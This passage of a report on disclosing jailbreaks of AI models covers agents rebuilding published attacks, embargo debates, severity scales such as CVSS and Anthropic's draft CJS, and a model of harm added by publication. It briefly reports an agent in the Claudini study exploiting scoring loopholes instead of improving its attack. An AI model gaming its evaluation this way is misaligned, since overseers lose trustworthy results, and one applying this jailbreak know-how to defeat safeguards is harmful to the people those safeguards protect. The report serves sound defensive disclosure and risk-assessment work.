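Constantin reports that the agents in Zero Energy formed hypotheses, ran experiments and repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests. A reader needs the same skills to get a difficult paper working. A finder should assume that agents will also get better at rebuilding attacks on AI, although this is a different task from breaking into a network and nobody has measured it as thoroughly.

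### Should a flaw found with AI count as already public?

Maintainers of open-source software have already had to decide how to handle disclosure when expertise is easy to get. On 28 April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large projects, raised the question on oss-security, a public mailing list. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), he described a flood of reports from people using language models. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw discovered this way, and to stop keeping such reports under embargo.

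Several people agreed. Bachmeyer (2026) argued that maintainers should treat these flaws as already public, since they cannot know who else has used the same tool and kept quiet. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, gave the best evidence, observing that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaw while it was still under embargo. Tarreau (2026) thought that embargoes now worked against security. He argued that restricting the strongest models would not prevent rediscovery, because a determined attacker could run a small model several times. He had begun to release fixes promptly and leave unnecessary details out of the public description.

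Embargoes also cause practical problems. Stanley wrote that handling so many reports in private was causing accidental leaks, and that developers were pasting embargoed material into public AI services to get help with fixes. Working in public would let a wider community help.

Stanley also passed on three arguments from colleagues who wanted to keep embargoes. The first was that under some business licences, the AI company promises not to train on a customer's prompts. The second was that new data takes about six months to reach a public model, longer than his projects' 90-day limit. The third was that the services are slow and expensive, so saying someone else could find the flaw with one amounts to saying anyone can find anything with enough time and money. In May, someone writing from an AI company's sales address argued that private reports let maintainers work at their own pace, while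 public ones put them under pressure and help attackers. Bachmeyer replied that secrecy itself can delay the patch. Stanley decided to keep discouraging unnecessary embargoes but not to abolish embargoes altogether.

The case for treating flaws as public is persuasive for open-source software, where every group can search the same code with the same tools, and for models with public weights. In *Claudini*, agents from two companies independently arrived at the same algorithmic idea, but two separate runs against the safeguard classifier produced very different methods that worked about equally well. For an attack on a model, whether someone else will find another way to exploit the same weakness therefore matters more than whether they will find the identical prompt.

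The case is weaker for a hosted model. Open-source maintainers often have to hold back a fix to keep a flaw secret, because the patch reveals it. The developer of a hosted model can deploy a fix without revealing the flaw, so an embargo need not leave anyone exposed for longer. Outsiders also cannot help much with safeguards they cannot see. The risk of rediscovery is still a good reason for the developer to fix the flaw quickly and for the finder to reject a long embargo, but it does not justify publishing a working prompt on the first day. Prompt injection against an open-source agent is much more like a flaw in other open-source software.

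The argument from cost is weaker now, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168. The six-month delay also protects only unpublished material, because an agent with internet access can read a paper the day it appears.

### Refusals, expert help and access to the target

Commercial agents may refuse to help. Some of the attacking models that Hagendorff and colleagues tested stopped after a successful jailbreak, citing safety. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, and checks that jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer work. These measures probably stop some people. But commercial models rebuilt all 30 attacks for Fang and colleagues, and a request to reproduce a published paper looks much the same whether it comes from a student or a criminal. An attacker who is refused can also switch to a model with public weights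 and remove its safeguards.

A better objection is that agents still need experts to guide them. General-purpose agents broke none of the defences in AutoAdvExBench, and it took an agent that Carlini and colleagues built specially for the task to break some. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) found in April that publicly available models could already do much of what Anthropic had restricted, but that getting reliable results was the hard part. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) points to a similar analysis, in which a smaller, cheaper model did as well as the leading ones but the user had to do more preparation.

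That preparation often needs to be done only once, because whoever builds a good system can share it. The need for help during a run also seems to be shrinking. On ExploitBench, occasional human hints raised Mythos's average only from 9.55 to 9.9 points out of 16.

Limited access is a firmer barrier, because an agent cannot read weights that a company keeps secret, and the company can ban an agent's accounts as easily as anyone else's. For an attack that needs hundreds of thousands of suspicious queries, the finder should therefore base her estimate mainly on account bans and much less on engineering time.

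Defenders use the same agents and may gain as much from them. Anthropic's Logan Graham said that partners with access to Mythos found many thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, according to The Decoder. A developer can also have an agent reproduce the attack in every new jailbreak paper and test it on the developer's own models the same day. This helps most when the developer can act on the results. It also weakens one argument for releasing attack code, because defenders who can reproduce an attack in half an hour have less need for the original code.

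### Repeating the reproduction test with an agent

A finder who wants to rely on a skill barrier should repeat her test with a current agent in place of the human engineers, under the same rules plus a spending limit. Before uploading an unpublished draft, she should make sure that the AI company will not train on it.

At least one run should use the strongest model that a likely attacker could obtain, and another should use a model with public weights and weak safeguards. Refusals should be recorded separately from failed attempts, because a refusal is evidence about one company's safeguards and a different model may not refuse. If the most capable models are available only with safeguards on, the developer or a government institute may be able to run the test without them.

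Agents make it affordable to repeat the test many times. GPT-5.5 cost $25 an attempt on ExploitBench. At that price, the 59 failed attempts needed to rule out a success rate of 5% or more would cost about $1,475. But runs of the same model tend to fail in the same places, so they are weaker evidence than attempts by 59 different people. All the models in AutoAdvExBench failed on the same 16 old defences, and a person who knew the old library might have succeeded. Testing several models and a few people is safer than testing one model many times.

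Someone should also check each apparent success by hand. In *Claudini*, an agent that had run out of real improvements began exploiting loopholes in the scoring, which lowered the error on its training task without improving the attack. Grading results on unseen questions, as in the test with people, guards against this.

If a run costs *c* on average and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker can expect to spend *c*/*p* for one success. For example, if an agent succeeds in 2 of 20 runs at $500 each, the expected cost of a success is $5,000. With so few successes, however, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%, and the expected cost anywhere from about $1,600 to $40,000. Readers can check or update a claim that an attack is "hard to reproduce" only if the record of the test includes the date, the exact model and software, the spending limit, the number of runs and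 successes, and any human help.

The record should also include a review date. A reasonable default is three months or the next major model release, whichever comes first. A perfect score on ExploitBench came only four months after the first results. The AI Security Institute reported that in April Mythos became the first model to complete the institute's earlier, weaker network, in 3 of 10 attempts. By November GPT-6.2 Astra could break into the hardest one every time.

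At the review, the finder reruns the test with the newest agents. If they now succeed cheaply without the details she withheld, withholding them no longer protects much, and she should tell the developer that the risk has risen. Because she cannot take back what she has published, she needs to compare how long the expertise barrier is likely to last with how long the flaw will stay open before she publishes. A barrier that should hold for three months is enough if the developer can fix the flaw in two weeks. If nobody can fully fix it, a test on today's agents cannot show that publication will still be safe next year.

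## Scoring how severe the attack is

A developer that receives several jailbreak reports at once has to decide which to fix first and how long to ask each finder to wait before publishing. Many security teams base these decisions on a severity score, which rates a flaw on a fixed list of factors. The skill needed to repeat an attack is an obvious factor to include, but the main schemes for scoring software flaws treat it very differently from one another, and the first scale designed for jailbreaks treats it differently again.

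### How software scores treat skill

The most widely used scheme is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains it. Raters begin with a base score, which is based on how an attacker could exploit the flaw and the damage that could follow. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* defines the base factors as constant over time and across users' environments, so a flaw's base score stays the same when someone releases an exploit.

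Attack complexity, which raters score as low or high, is the base factor that sounds most like a measure of skill. In version 4, raters choose "high" if the attacker must get around a particular defence or obtain a secret specific to the target. They assume the attacker already knows the target system well, and they do not record how much the attacker needs to know. An attack that only ten people in the world could carry out may therefore get the same value as one that any programmer could.

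Raters can account for published exploits with a separate factor called exploit maturity. In CVSS version 3.1, which many organisations still use, they multiply the base score by 0.91 if no exploit code exists, 0.94 for a proof of concept, 0.97 for code that works in most situations and 1 for code that works everywhere or runs by itself. A flaw with a base score of 10 scores 9.1 with no public code and 10 with a tool that anyone can download. Both scores are in the critical band, which starts at 9.

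Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (July 2026) cites research in which choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based repair rules for federal agencies with a decision tree called SSVC. Analysts using SSVC record whether a flaw has no known exploitation, a public proof of concept or active attacks, and can automate this check to run daily.

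Microsoft's older scheme, DREAD, included a score for reproducibility. The name stands for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. In a version Microsoft published in 2003, raters gave each factor 1 to 3 points, and a total of 12 or more meant high risk. Reproducibility earned 3 points if the attack worked every time and 1 if it was very hard to repeat even for someone who knew about the flaw. Skill came under exploitability, which earned 3 points if a novice programmer could carry out the attack quickly and 1 if every attempt needed an extremely skilled person.

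DREAD's "reproducibility" score therefore mostly measured reliability, and its exploitability score came closer to measuring the skill an attack requires. Microsoft had dropped the scheme by 2008, largely because different people gave the same flaw different ratings. Some users had also always given discoverability the maximum score, because a low one seemed to reward keeping a flaw secret.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, includes a factor called "skill level" in its risk rating method. The factor runs from 1 for no technical skills to 9 for the skills of a professional penetration tester. It describes the people likely to attack, so more skill means a higher risk. Some online calculators based on the method reverse the scale and rate the skill the attack requires instead. A finder who copies a number from one scale to the other could rate an attack that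 only experts can carry out as one that anybody can.

OWASP's raters average eight such factors to estimate likelihood, then combine the result with an estimate of impact. Suppose a flaw that is unknown and difficult to exploit has an average of 4.5, which counts as a medium likelihood. If someone publishes an automatic tool, ease of exploit rises from 3 to 9 and public awareness from 1 to 9. The average then rises to 6.25, which counts as high. The OWASP rating is thus much more sensitive to publication than CVSS.

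### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026, after a disputed jailbreak report led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5. Quartz (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners working on the scale. It covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking and has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

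Raters score a jailbreak on four axes. The descriptions of ease of weaponization in this table come from the wording Anthropic announced on 30 June, which Resilient Cyber reproduces.

| Axis | Question for the rater | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Widely available tools or models can do the same | The model performs like an expert or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused |
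| Breadth of capability gain | On how many different targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

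The scale scores two kinds of expertise separately. Capability gain, which has a maximum score of 4, concerns expertise in hacking. Ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using and jailbreaking language models. Raters reduce the capability gain score if the model mixes many useless answers with good ones, because the attacker then needs an expert's judgement to tell them apart. A jailbreak might provide abilities that no other tool does, but be so awkward that only a practised red-teamer can use it.

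Raters score ease of weaponization as if the attacker already has the "recipe" for the jailbreak, so the score roughly reflects how hard the attack is to reproduce for someone who has the complete method. Discoverability covers how the attacker gets the recipe, whether by finding it independently or by reading about it. Techniques that testers could find with standard red-team effort fall between the two extremes of discoverability, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026).

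If *C*, *B*, *W* and *D* are the scores for capability gain, breadth, weaponization and discoverability, the total is

*S* = *C* + *B* + *W* + *D*, provided that *C* is greater than 0

Raters convert the total into a provisional level from 0 to 4. If *C* is 0, they stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is. In Mitchell's examples from the draft's scale, a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a common database attack, taken from ordinary tutorials, is CJS-0.

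Raters can raise the provisional level if they think it understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it. The jailbreak may have produced something dangerous in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. It may exploit something so basic to the model that a fix will take a long time, which would apply to Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Or it may be much more dangerous when combined with another unfixed problem.

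### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell was a flaw in log4j, a free component that programs use to record their activity. It became public in December 2021, and attackers soon exploited it widely. Wilburn and Schmidt (2022), in *Log4Shell and Endemic Vulnerabilities in Open Source Libraries*, attribute much of the damage to the number of products that had log4j built in. KnowBe4 reports in *The Recent Log4J Vulnerability Equation* that the flaw received the maximum CVSS score of 10.

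Anthropic imagines three cases in which someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the Log4Shell flaw. Two are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could find it. In those cases the jailbreak gives an attacker something valuable and new, so capability gain is high. The third is set today, when every security scanner detects the flaw. The model does the same thing as in the first two cases, but capability gain is 0 and the scoring ends at CJS-0.

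If the 2021 jailbreak worked only on Log4Shell, it would score 0 for breadth, which would lower its total even though it had exposed much of the internet. Raters may raise the level in a case like this, because Log4Shell was a critical flaw that was hard to find and present in a huge number of products.

The flaw's CVSS base score is still 10, because anyone running an unpatched copy is in as much danger as before. The two scores differ because CVSS rates the flaw in log4j, while CJS rates what the jailbreak adds for the attacker. A CJS level can therefore fall over time without any action by the developer, because other tools catch up. The rule against lowering a level applies within one assessment, so a later assessment can come out lower.

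The zero-gain rule is sensible, since blocking a model from revealing what a free scanner finds protects nobody. But it favours Anthropic in the Fable 5 dispute, because the company had argued that less capable models could do what the reported jailbreak did. Outsiders can check such a claim by giving other models the same task.

### Two jailbreaks that differ only in skill

This example compares two invented hacking jailbreaks. A specialist team found each one after months of work and reported it in confidence. Both get equally useful help from the model on the same number of attack types. The first is a prompt that anyone can paste. The second works only for someone who can steer a long conversation and recognise when to start again. To keep the arithmetic simple, each axis in this example is scored from 0 to 4, and the scores are the author's judgement.

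| Axis | Paste-in prompt | Expert-only method |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 |
| Breadth | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponization | 4 | 1 |
| Discoverability while confidential | 0 | 0 |
| Total while confidential | 10 | 7 |
| Discoverability after full publication | 4 | 4 |
| Total after full publication | 14 | 11 |

The difference in skill accounts for 3 of 16 possible points. It changes the final level only if the two totals fall on opposite sides of a boundary between levels. Under CVSS, the two would probably get the same base score because no base factor measures expertise.

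Publication adds 4 points to both totals, but the levels are exponential, so the same change in score adds more risk when the starting total is higher. Suppose each point doubles the risk. Publishing the paste-in prompt then raises the risk from 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ units, an increase of 15,360. Publishing the expert-only method raises it from 2⁷ to 2¹¹, an increase of 1,920. The added risk is eight times as large for the prompt.

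### Diffusion, and a method for other attacks

Four days before Anthropic announced its four axes, CNAS proposed a different set for the US government to use. Universality ranges from one prompt to many prompts across several fields. Depth is whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task by an agent. "Unlocks" is how dangerous the resulting help is, including whether people could already get it elsewhere. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

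Diffusion covers what CJS scores separately as ease of weaponization and discoverability. CNAS describes it as a progression in which an attack is first limited to a single sophisticated team, then spreads as moderately capable groups share methods, then is published openly as a technique, and finally is published openly as a prompt. The last two stages are especially useful for deciding what to publish, because they separate releasing an explanation from releasing something ready to use. Raters using the CJS draft score ease of weaponization as if the attacker already had the whole recipe, so withholding the prompt can lower only the discoverability score. The draft does not explain how to score a paper that gives the idea but leaves out the parts that make it work.

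However, CNAS's steps are not always in the right order. Boundary Point Jailbreaking is published openly, but reproducing it from the paper still takes substantial work. More people could successfully use a finished prompt shared among a few moderately capable groups. To measure diffusion, a rater needs the results of a reproduction test as well as the publication record.

CNAS does not assign points to its axes or give a formula for combining them. Its main advantage is that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the US government's AI testing body) and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants on other companies' models and then assess it. Its depth axis would also be a useful addition to CJS, because a jailbreak that keeps working throughout a long agent task can help carry out a whole intrusion, while one that works for a single exchange may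 produce only advice.

Neither set of axes suits adversarial examples or poisoning attacks very well. FRAME, a method published in 2025 for assessing the risks of attacks on machine learning, covers a much wider range. It estimates how feasible each known attack would be against a particular system, based on where and how the system runs, what the attack requires and the results of earlier research. A language model adapts the assessment to the system, so the owner can complete it without being an expert in such attacks. FRAME's developers tried it on six real applications and reported that the results agreed closely with experts' analyses.

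This approach handles access well. If an attack needs a model's internal parameters and the owner keeps them secret, the attack is less feasible, whatever success rate its inventors reported. But the approach relies on earlier research, which is a weakness when published success rates are inflated or come only from laboratory tests. FRAME also assesses the risk to one system's owner, whereas a finder deciding whether to publish has to consider every system the attack might work on.

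### Scores that are out of date after publication

CJS raters give a hard-to-find jailbreak 0 for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but they give it the maximum score once she publishes it in full. A developer might therefore rate a report CJS-2, agree that it is not urgent and let the reporter publish. Publication could then raise the same jailbreak to CJS-3 or CJS-4, because the low rating depended on keeping it secret.

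The remedy is to score the jailbreak at least twice, once under current conditions and once as if the planned publication had already happened. A finder choosing between publishing an outline and a full prompt can score both options. The post-publication scores should guide what to release, while the current score helps the developer decide how urgently to act. Anyone using a score later also needs its date, since capability gain falls as other tools improve and ease of weaponization may rise as AI agents do more of the work.

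The wording on confidentiality is also ambiguous. If a beginner stumbles on a jailbreak in ten minutes and reports it privately, a rater could give it the maximum for discoverability because it is so easy to find, or 0 because a trusted reporter is keeping it quiet. The maximum is safer, since other beginners who haven't agreed to keep it quiet can find it too.

### What adding the scores hides

Adding points is reasonable if each point, on any axis, multiplies the risk by the same factor *k*, because the risk is then proportional to *k*^(*C* + *B* + *W* + *D*). The scale needs a special rule for zero capability gain because a score of 0 only multiplies the risk by *k*⁰, or 1. Without the rule, a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could still get a high total for being easy and public.

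Adding up the scores assumes that a step on one axis matters as much as a step on another, and there is no evidence for that. With the same illustrative 0-to-4 axes, suppose a confidential jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain, 2 for breadth, 1 for weaponization and 0 for discoverability, a total of 7. A public one scores 1, 2, 4 and 4, a total of 11. The public jailbreak deserves quicker attention because people can use it today, but it gives them little they didn't have. The confidential one could be far more damaging if it leaked, but the leak would only raise its discoverability to 4 and its total to 11, so a developer that saw only the totals would treat the two as equally serious.

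CVSS users reduce this problem by publishing the value of each factor alongside the score. A CJS level should come with its four axis scores for the same reason.

Resilient Cyber raises a different objection, that the four axes leave out what the jailbroken model is connected to. The same technique is much more dangerous against a model that controls a company's production systems than against a customer service chatbot. CVSS has a separate group of environmental factors for such differences, but Resilient Cyber predicts that most organisations would skip the extra work of scoring them for jailbreaks, as they did with CVSS. For a disclosure decision, the developer would only need to score the jailbreak against the model's most sensitive known use.

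### Who assigns the score

A developer that grades reports about its own products benefits from giving low grades, because it can then advertise that its model withstood testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies dispute the severity of FAR.AI's findings, and that a report in one company's top category might be rated as minor at another. Both researchers find or test jailbreaks, so they benefit from high grades, but their complaint about unpublished grading rules does not depend on whose grades are right.

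The CJS draft partly answers the complaint by making the rules public. Its ban on lowering a calculated level also stops a developer from scoring a jailbreak honestly and then discounting the result. But a developer that wants a lower level can still score the jailbreak lower on the axes. The choice between 0 and 1 for capability gain matters most. A jailbreak that scores 3 for breadth, 4 for weaponization and 4 for discoverability has a total of 12 if capability gain is 1, but is rated "informational" if capability gain is 0.

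Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and propose letting finders appeal to an independent expert. If the company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to sign off, and the decision would appear in published statistics. A company could still underrate a particular report, but the statistics would reveal a habit of doing so. Resilient Cyber would go further and move the scale itself to an outside standards body, preferably OWASP, whose AI Vulnerability Scoring System had reached version 0.8 by July 2026 and covers poisoning and misbehaving agents as well as jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's writer is a founding member of the OWASP project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and NIST.

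An independent rater would remove the conflict of interest but not honest disagreement. Ratings are inconsistent even under CVSS, which has much more detailed definitions than CJS. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder et al., 2023), 59 people rated flaws they had already rated in an earlier survey, and 68% gave different severity ratings the second time. The CJS axes require harder judgements, such as whether a model's answer would speed up an expert. If two raters differed by one point on each of the four axes, their totals could differ by 4. Two people should therefore score each jailbreak separately and report both results if they cannot agree.

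### Changes since July 2026

Anthropic called its scale an early draft and asked universities, companies, civil society and governments to criticise it. It also opened a programme for researchers to submit possible hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave asked other developers to join the work and extend it to other catastrophic risks. The scale's structure would be fairly easy to adapt to biology, but the baseline would be harder to establish. A rater can run a scanner to check for a software flaw, but testing whether a novice could already have made a pathogen without the model is slow and dangerous.

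In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. It grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), and these closely resemble three of the CJS axes. A common rating would make it easier to compare reports sent to different companies. But as long as each company assigns its own scores, finders will still need a way to challenge them.

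## Estimating the harm that publication would add

A severity score measures how dangerous an attack is, but someone deciding whether to publish it needs to estimate how much more harm would follow if she published than if she kept quiet. A jailbreak that thousands of people already share might get the top level on Anthropic's draft scale, yet one more paper about it would add almost no harm. Publishing a jailbreak with a moderate score could add a great deal if nobody but its finder knows about it.

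### Adding up the groups

The same publication helps people with different skills by different amounts, so it makes sense to estimate each group separately. If *N* is the number of people in a group who would try the attack in a year, *p*₀ their chance of success without publication, *p*₁ their chance with it, and *h* the average harm from a success, then

added harm = Σ *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *h*

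where Σ means adding up the groups. "Success" here means getting the attack to work. The value of *h* therefore has to allow for whatever the attacker must still do afterwards.

Researchers already model AI misuse in much the same way. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the yearly number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, add up the different kinds of attack, and subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. The finder instead subtracts the harm that would occur if they kept quiet.

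The following example, in which every number is invented, compares publishing a reusable prompt with publishing an algorithm without its code.

| Group | People who would try | Prompt: chance of success | Prompt: added successes | Algorithm: chance of success | Algorithm: added successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10,000 | 0 → 0.6 | 6,000 | 0 → 0 | 0 |
| Practitioners | 500 | 0.02 → 0.9 | 440 | 0 → 0.02 | 10 |
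| Specialists | 20 | 0.5 → 0.95 | 9 | 0.1 → 0.4 | 6 |
| Total | 10,520 | | 6,449 | | 16 |

Publishing the prompt adds about 400 times as many successes as publishing the algorithm. But AI agents can now rebuild many published attacks. If they gave each novice a 5% chance of success with the algorithm, the algorithm's total would rise from 16 successes to 516.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Each success counts as one unit of harm except in the last row.

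| Assumption | Prompt | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 6,449 | 16 |
| Agents give novices a 5% chance with the algorithm | 6,449 | 516 |
| Half as many novices try | 3,449 | 16 |
| Twice as many specialists try | 6,458 | 22 |
| Half of novices could get equally good help anyway | 3,449 | 16 |
| A practitioner's success does 10 times as much harm as a novice's, and a specialist's 1,000 times | 19,400 | 6,100 |

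The total for the prompt depends most on the number of novices and what they could already do. The total for the algorithm depends heavily on whether novices can succeed at all. If one in 625 of them did, the total would double. No affordable reproduction test could rule that out, since it would take almost 1,900 failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that the success rate was lower than that.

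The last row changes the comparison most. If specialists do far more harm per success, publishing the prompt is only about three times as harmful as publishing the algorithm. Agents also matter much less in that case, because 500 extra successes by novices would raise the algorithm's total harm by only 8%.

The most important inputs are also the hardest to estimate. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine security experts to estimate how AI would change one kind of cyberattack. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while an estimate of the number of attackers has no upper limit. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now.

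Even the total harm from existing crime is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to give any figure for biological weapons.

Some of these errors cancel out when the finder compares two ways of publishing the same attack. If she has overestimated the harm from every group tenfold, both totals are ten times too high but their ratio is still right. Errors about the relative harm done by novices and specialists don't cancel, so she should try several values and see whether her choice changes. If she has no usable numbers, she can withhold details that could "materially increase attack capability", as *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark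 v1.0* did.

The baseline *p*₀ also needs care, because some novices may not need the published attack. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult tasks relevant to biological security, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty in getting information with possible harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and such information is not necessarily what a developer's strictest safeguards are meant to block. Still, a finder should check what the target model and its competitors will answer without a jailbreak before entering zero for novices.

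Novices who get answers from a jailbroken model may also gain little from them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a trial in which 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no biology experience, planned how to acquire a dangerous virus. One group had only internet search, another had a model without safeguards, and a third had a safeguarded model plus a jailbreak written by an expert. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, despite having an extra day, while the group using the model without safeguards did significantly better. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak had made the model much less capable.

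The trial had eight people in a group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warns against applying the result to all jailbreaks. Later tests found that stronger models lose less of their ability when jailbroken. But the trial shows why counting the people who can paste a prompt is not enough to estimate harm. If 60% of novices get the prompt to work and 1% of those complete every later step, 0.6% of novices cause harm.

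### How long the attack keeps working

The total so far assumes the attack works for a whole year. If it works for only *T* days and attempts are spread evenly, the finder can multiply the total by *T*/365. If a developer blocks the prompt after three days, the prompt adds about 53 successes instead of 6,449. If nobody can block the algorithm and agents give novices a 5% chance of success, the algorithm adds 516 over the year, almost ten times as many. The prompt would have to work for about 29 days to add that many.

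Attempts probably won't be spread evenly, because publicity attracts people immediately. If half of the year's attempts came in the first three days, the prompt would add more than 3,200 successes before the fix. But someone whose plan needs months of help would gain little from three days of access. The right value of *T* therefore depends on both how long the misuse takes and how fast the developer fixes the problem.

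Anthropic's 2025 report gives some idea of how fast a developer can update a safeguard. The company used language models to generate variations on known jailbreaks, then trained a new safeguard classifier on them. The success rate of attacks that testers had made later fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, although deploying it could take days. The new classifier also blocked more harmless questions. Its false alarm rate on one set of advanced biology questions was 21.5%, up from 17.9% for the previous version.

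Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than 10 to 20 percent of days. It also assumed that weapons developers would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so these gaps would be of limited use to them. This forecast covered only one company's safeguards, and Boundary Point Jailbreaking has since shown that some attacks still work after the notice period ends. A finder should use the developer's record on similar reports if she can get it, and otherwise estimate the harm with more than one value of *T*.

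### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Publication can also prevent harm, and the finder should subtract that from the total. One way to estimate this benefit is to count the attacks a fix would stop. In the example, 10 practitioners and 10 specialists would succeed with the prompt without publication, so a complete fix could prevent at most 20 successes, compared with the 6,449 that publishing the prompt for a year would add. For the algorithm, a fix could prevent at most 2 successes, and publication would add 16.

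A private report may lead to the same fix without helping attackers, so the benefit of publication is only what it adds to such a report. That benefit can still be substantial if publication leads to a defence that stops many other attacks, because it is then no longer limited to the 20 successes. The strongest reason to publish a jailbreak is therefore usually a general lesson rather than the particular prompt.

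Shevlane and Dafoe provide a framework for this comparison. They ask whether attackers would discover the knowledge independently or get it from one another, and whether they could understand and apply it. These questions correspond to *p*₀ and *p*₁. They also ask whether defenders would have known anyway, how many more people would work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it would be to put into use.

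These tests tend to favour publishing software flaws. Attackers have a good chance of finding the flaws independently, a patch often takes only weeks and removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it. The case for publishing is much weaker in other fields. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, and locksmiths called Blaze irresponsible. Nuclear research is a more extreme case, since publishing a centrifuge design does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

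Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warn AI researchers against adopting the norms of software security. Teams that released text generators around 2019 argued that attackers could build their own, that publication would help defenders, and that "security through obscurity" does not work. Each argument can hold for a software flaw without holding for other technologies. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software.

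They were thinking of misuses such as imitating a chief executive's voice on the telephone, which exploits people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. Jailbreaks of hosted models are easier to fix than that habit, though often only in part. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), which applies the framework to the release of whole models, notes that publication does less good the harder a flaw is to fix. By that standard, publishing a jailbreak of a hosted model does less good than publishing a software flaw, but more than publishing a way to clone voices.

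The software arguments are still common in papers on attacks. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), which presents a jailbreak of GPT-5.4, calls concealing the method security through obscurity and says it has limited benefit. Its researchers had told OpenAI first and removed harmful content from the published examples. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), which covers attacks that retrain a model through a company's own service, argues that motivated adversaries would probably find them independently. Both arguments may be right about specialists. But in the example, publishing the prompt would still add 6,440 successes even if all 20 specialists already had it.

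Another argument is that an attack works on too few systems to matter. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reports that only 7% of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen model also worked when replayed once against a Llama model with the same defence. The paper concludes that its collection of attacks would add little for attackers, and offers it only on request. Replaying the exact wording once understates what someone could do by adapting it, and the figure does not measure the danger to Qwen's users. A better reason to think the collection adds little is that anyone can download both models and train away the refusals.

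A finder also cannot assume that publishing an attack will help defenders. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counted 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers in its sample from security conferences and journals. The numbers were closer in AI venues, with 332 attack papers and 297 defence papers. These counts do not measure how often an attack paper leads to a defence, and one good defence may work against many attacks. But they are a reason to ask who would build the defence before counting it as a benefit of publication.

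One part of the framework conflicts with the added-harm sum. Researchers often say that someone else will soon publish the same thing, or that their paper adds little to the existing literature. If true, either claim means a higher *p*₀ and so a smaller estimate of added harm. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set both claims aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If ten papers each raise 10,000 novices' chance of success by five percentage points, each adds 500 successes, but together they add 5,000.

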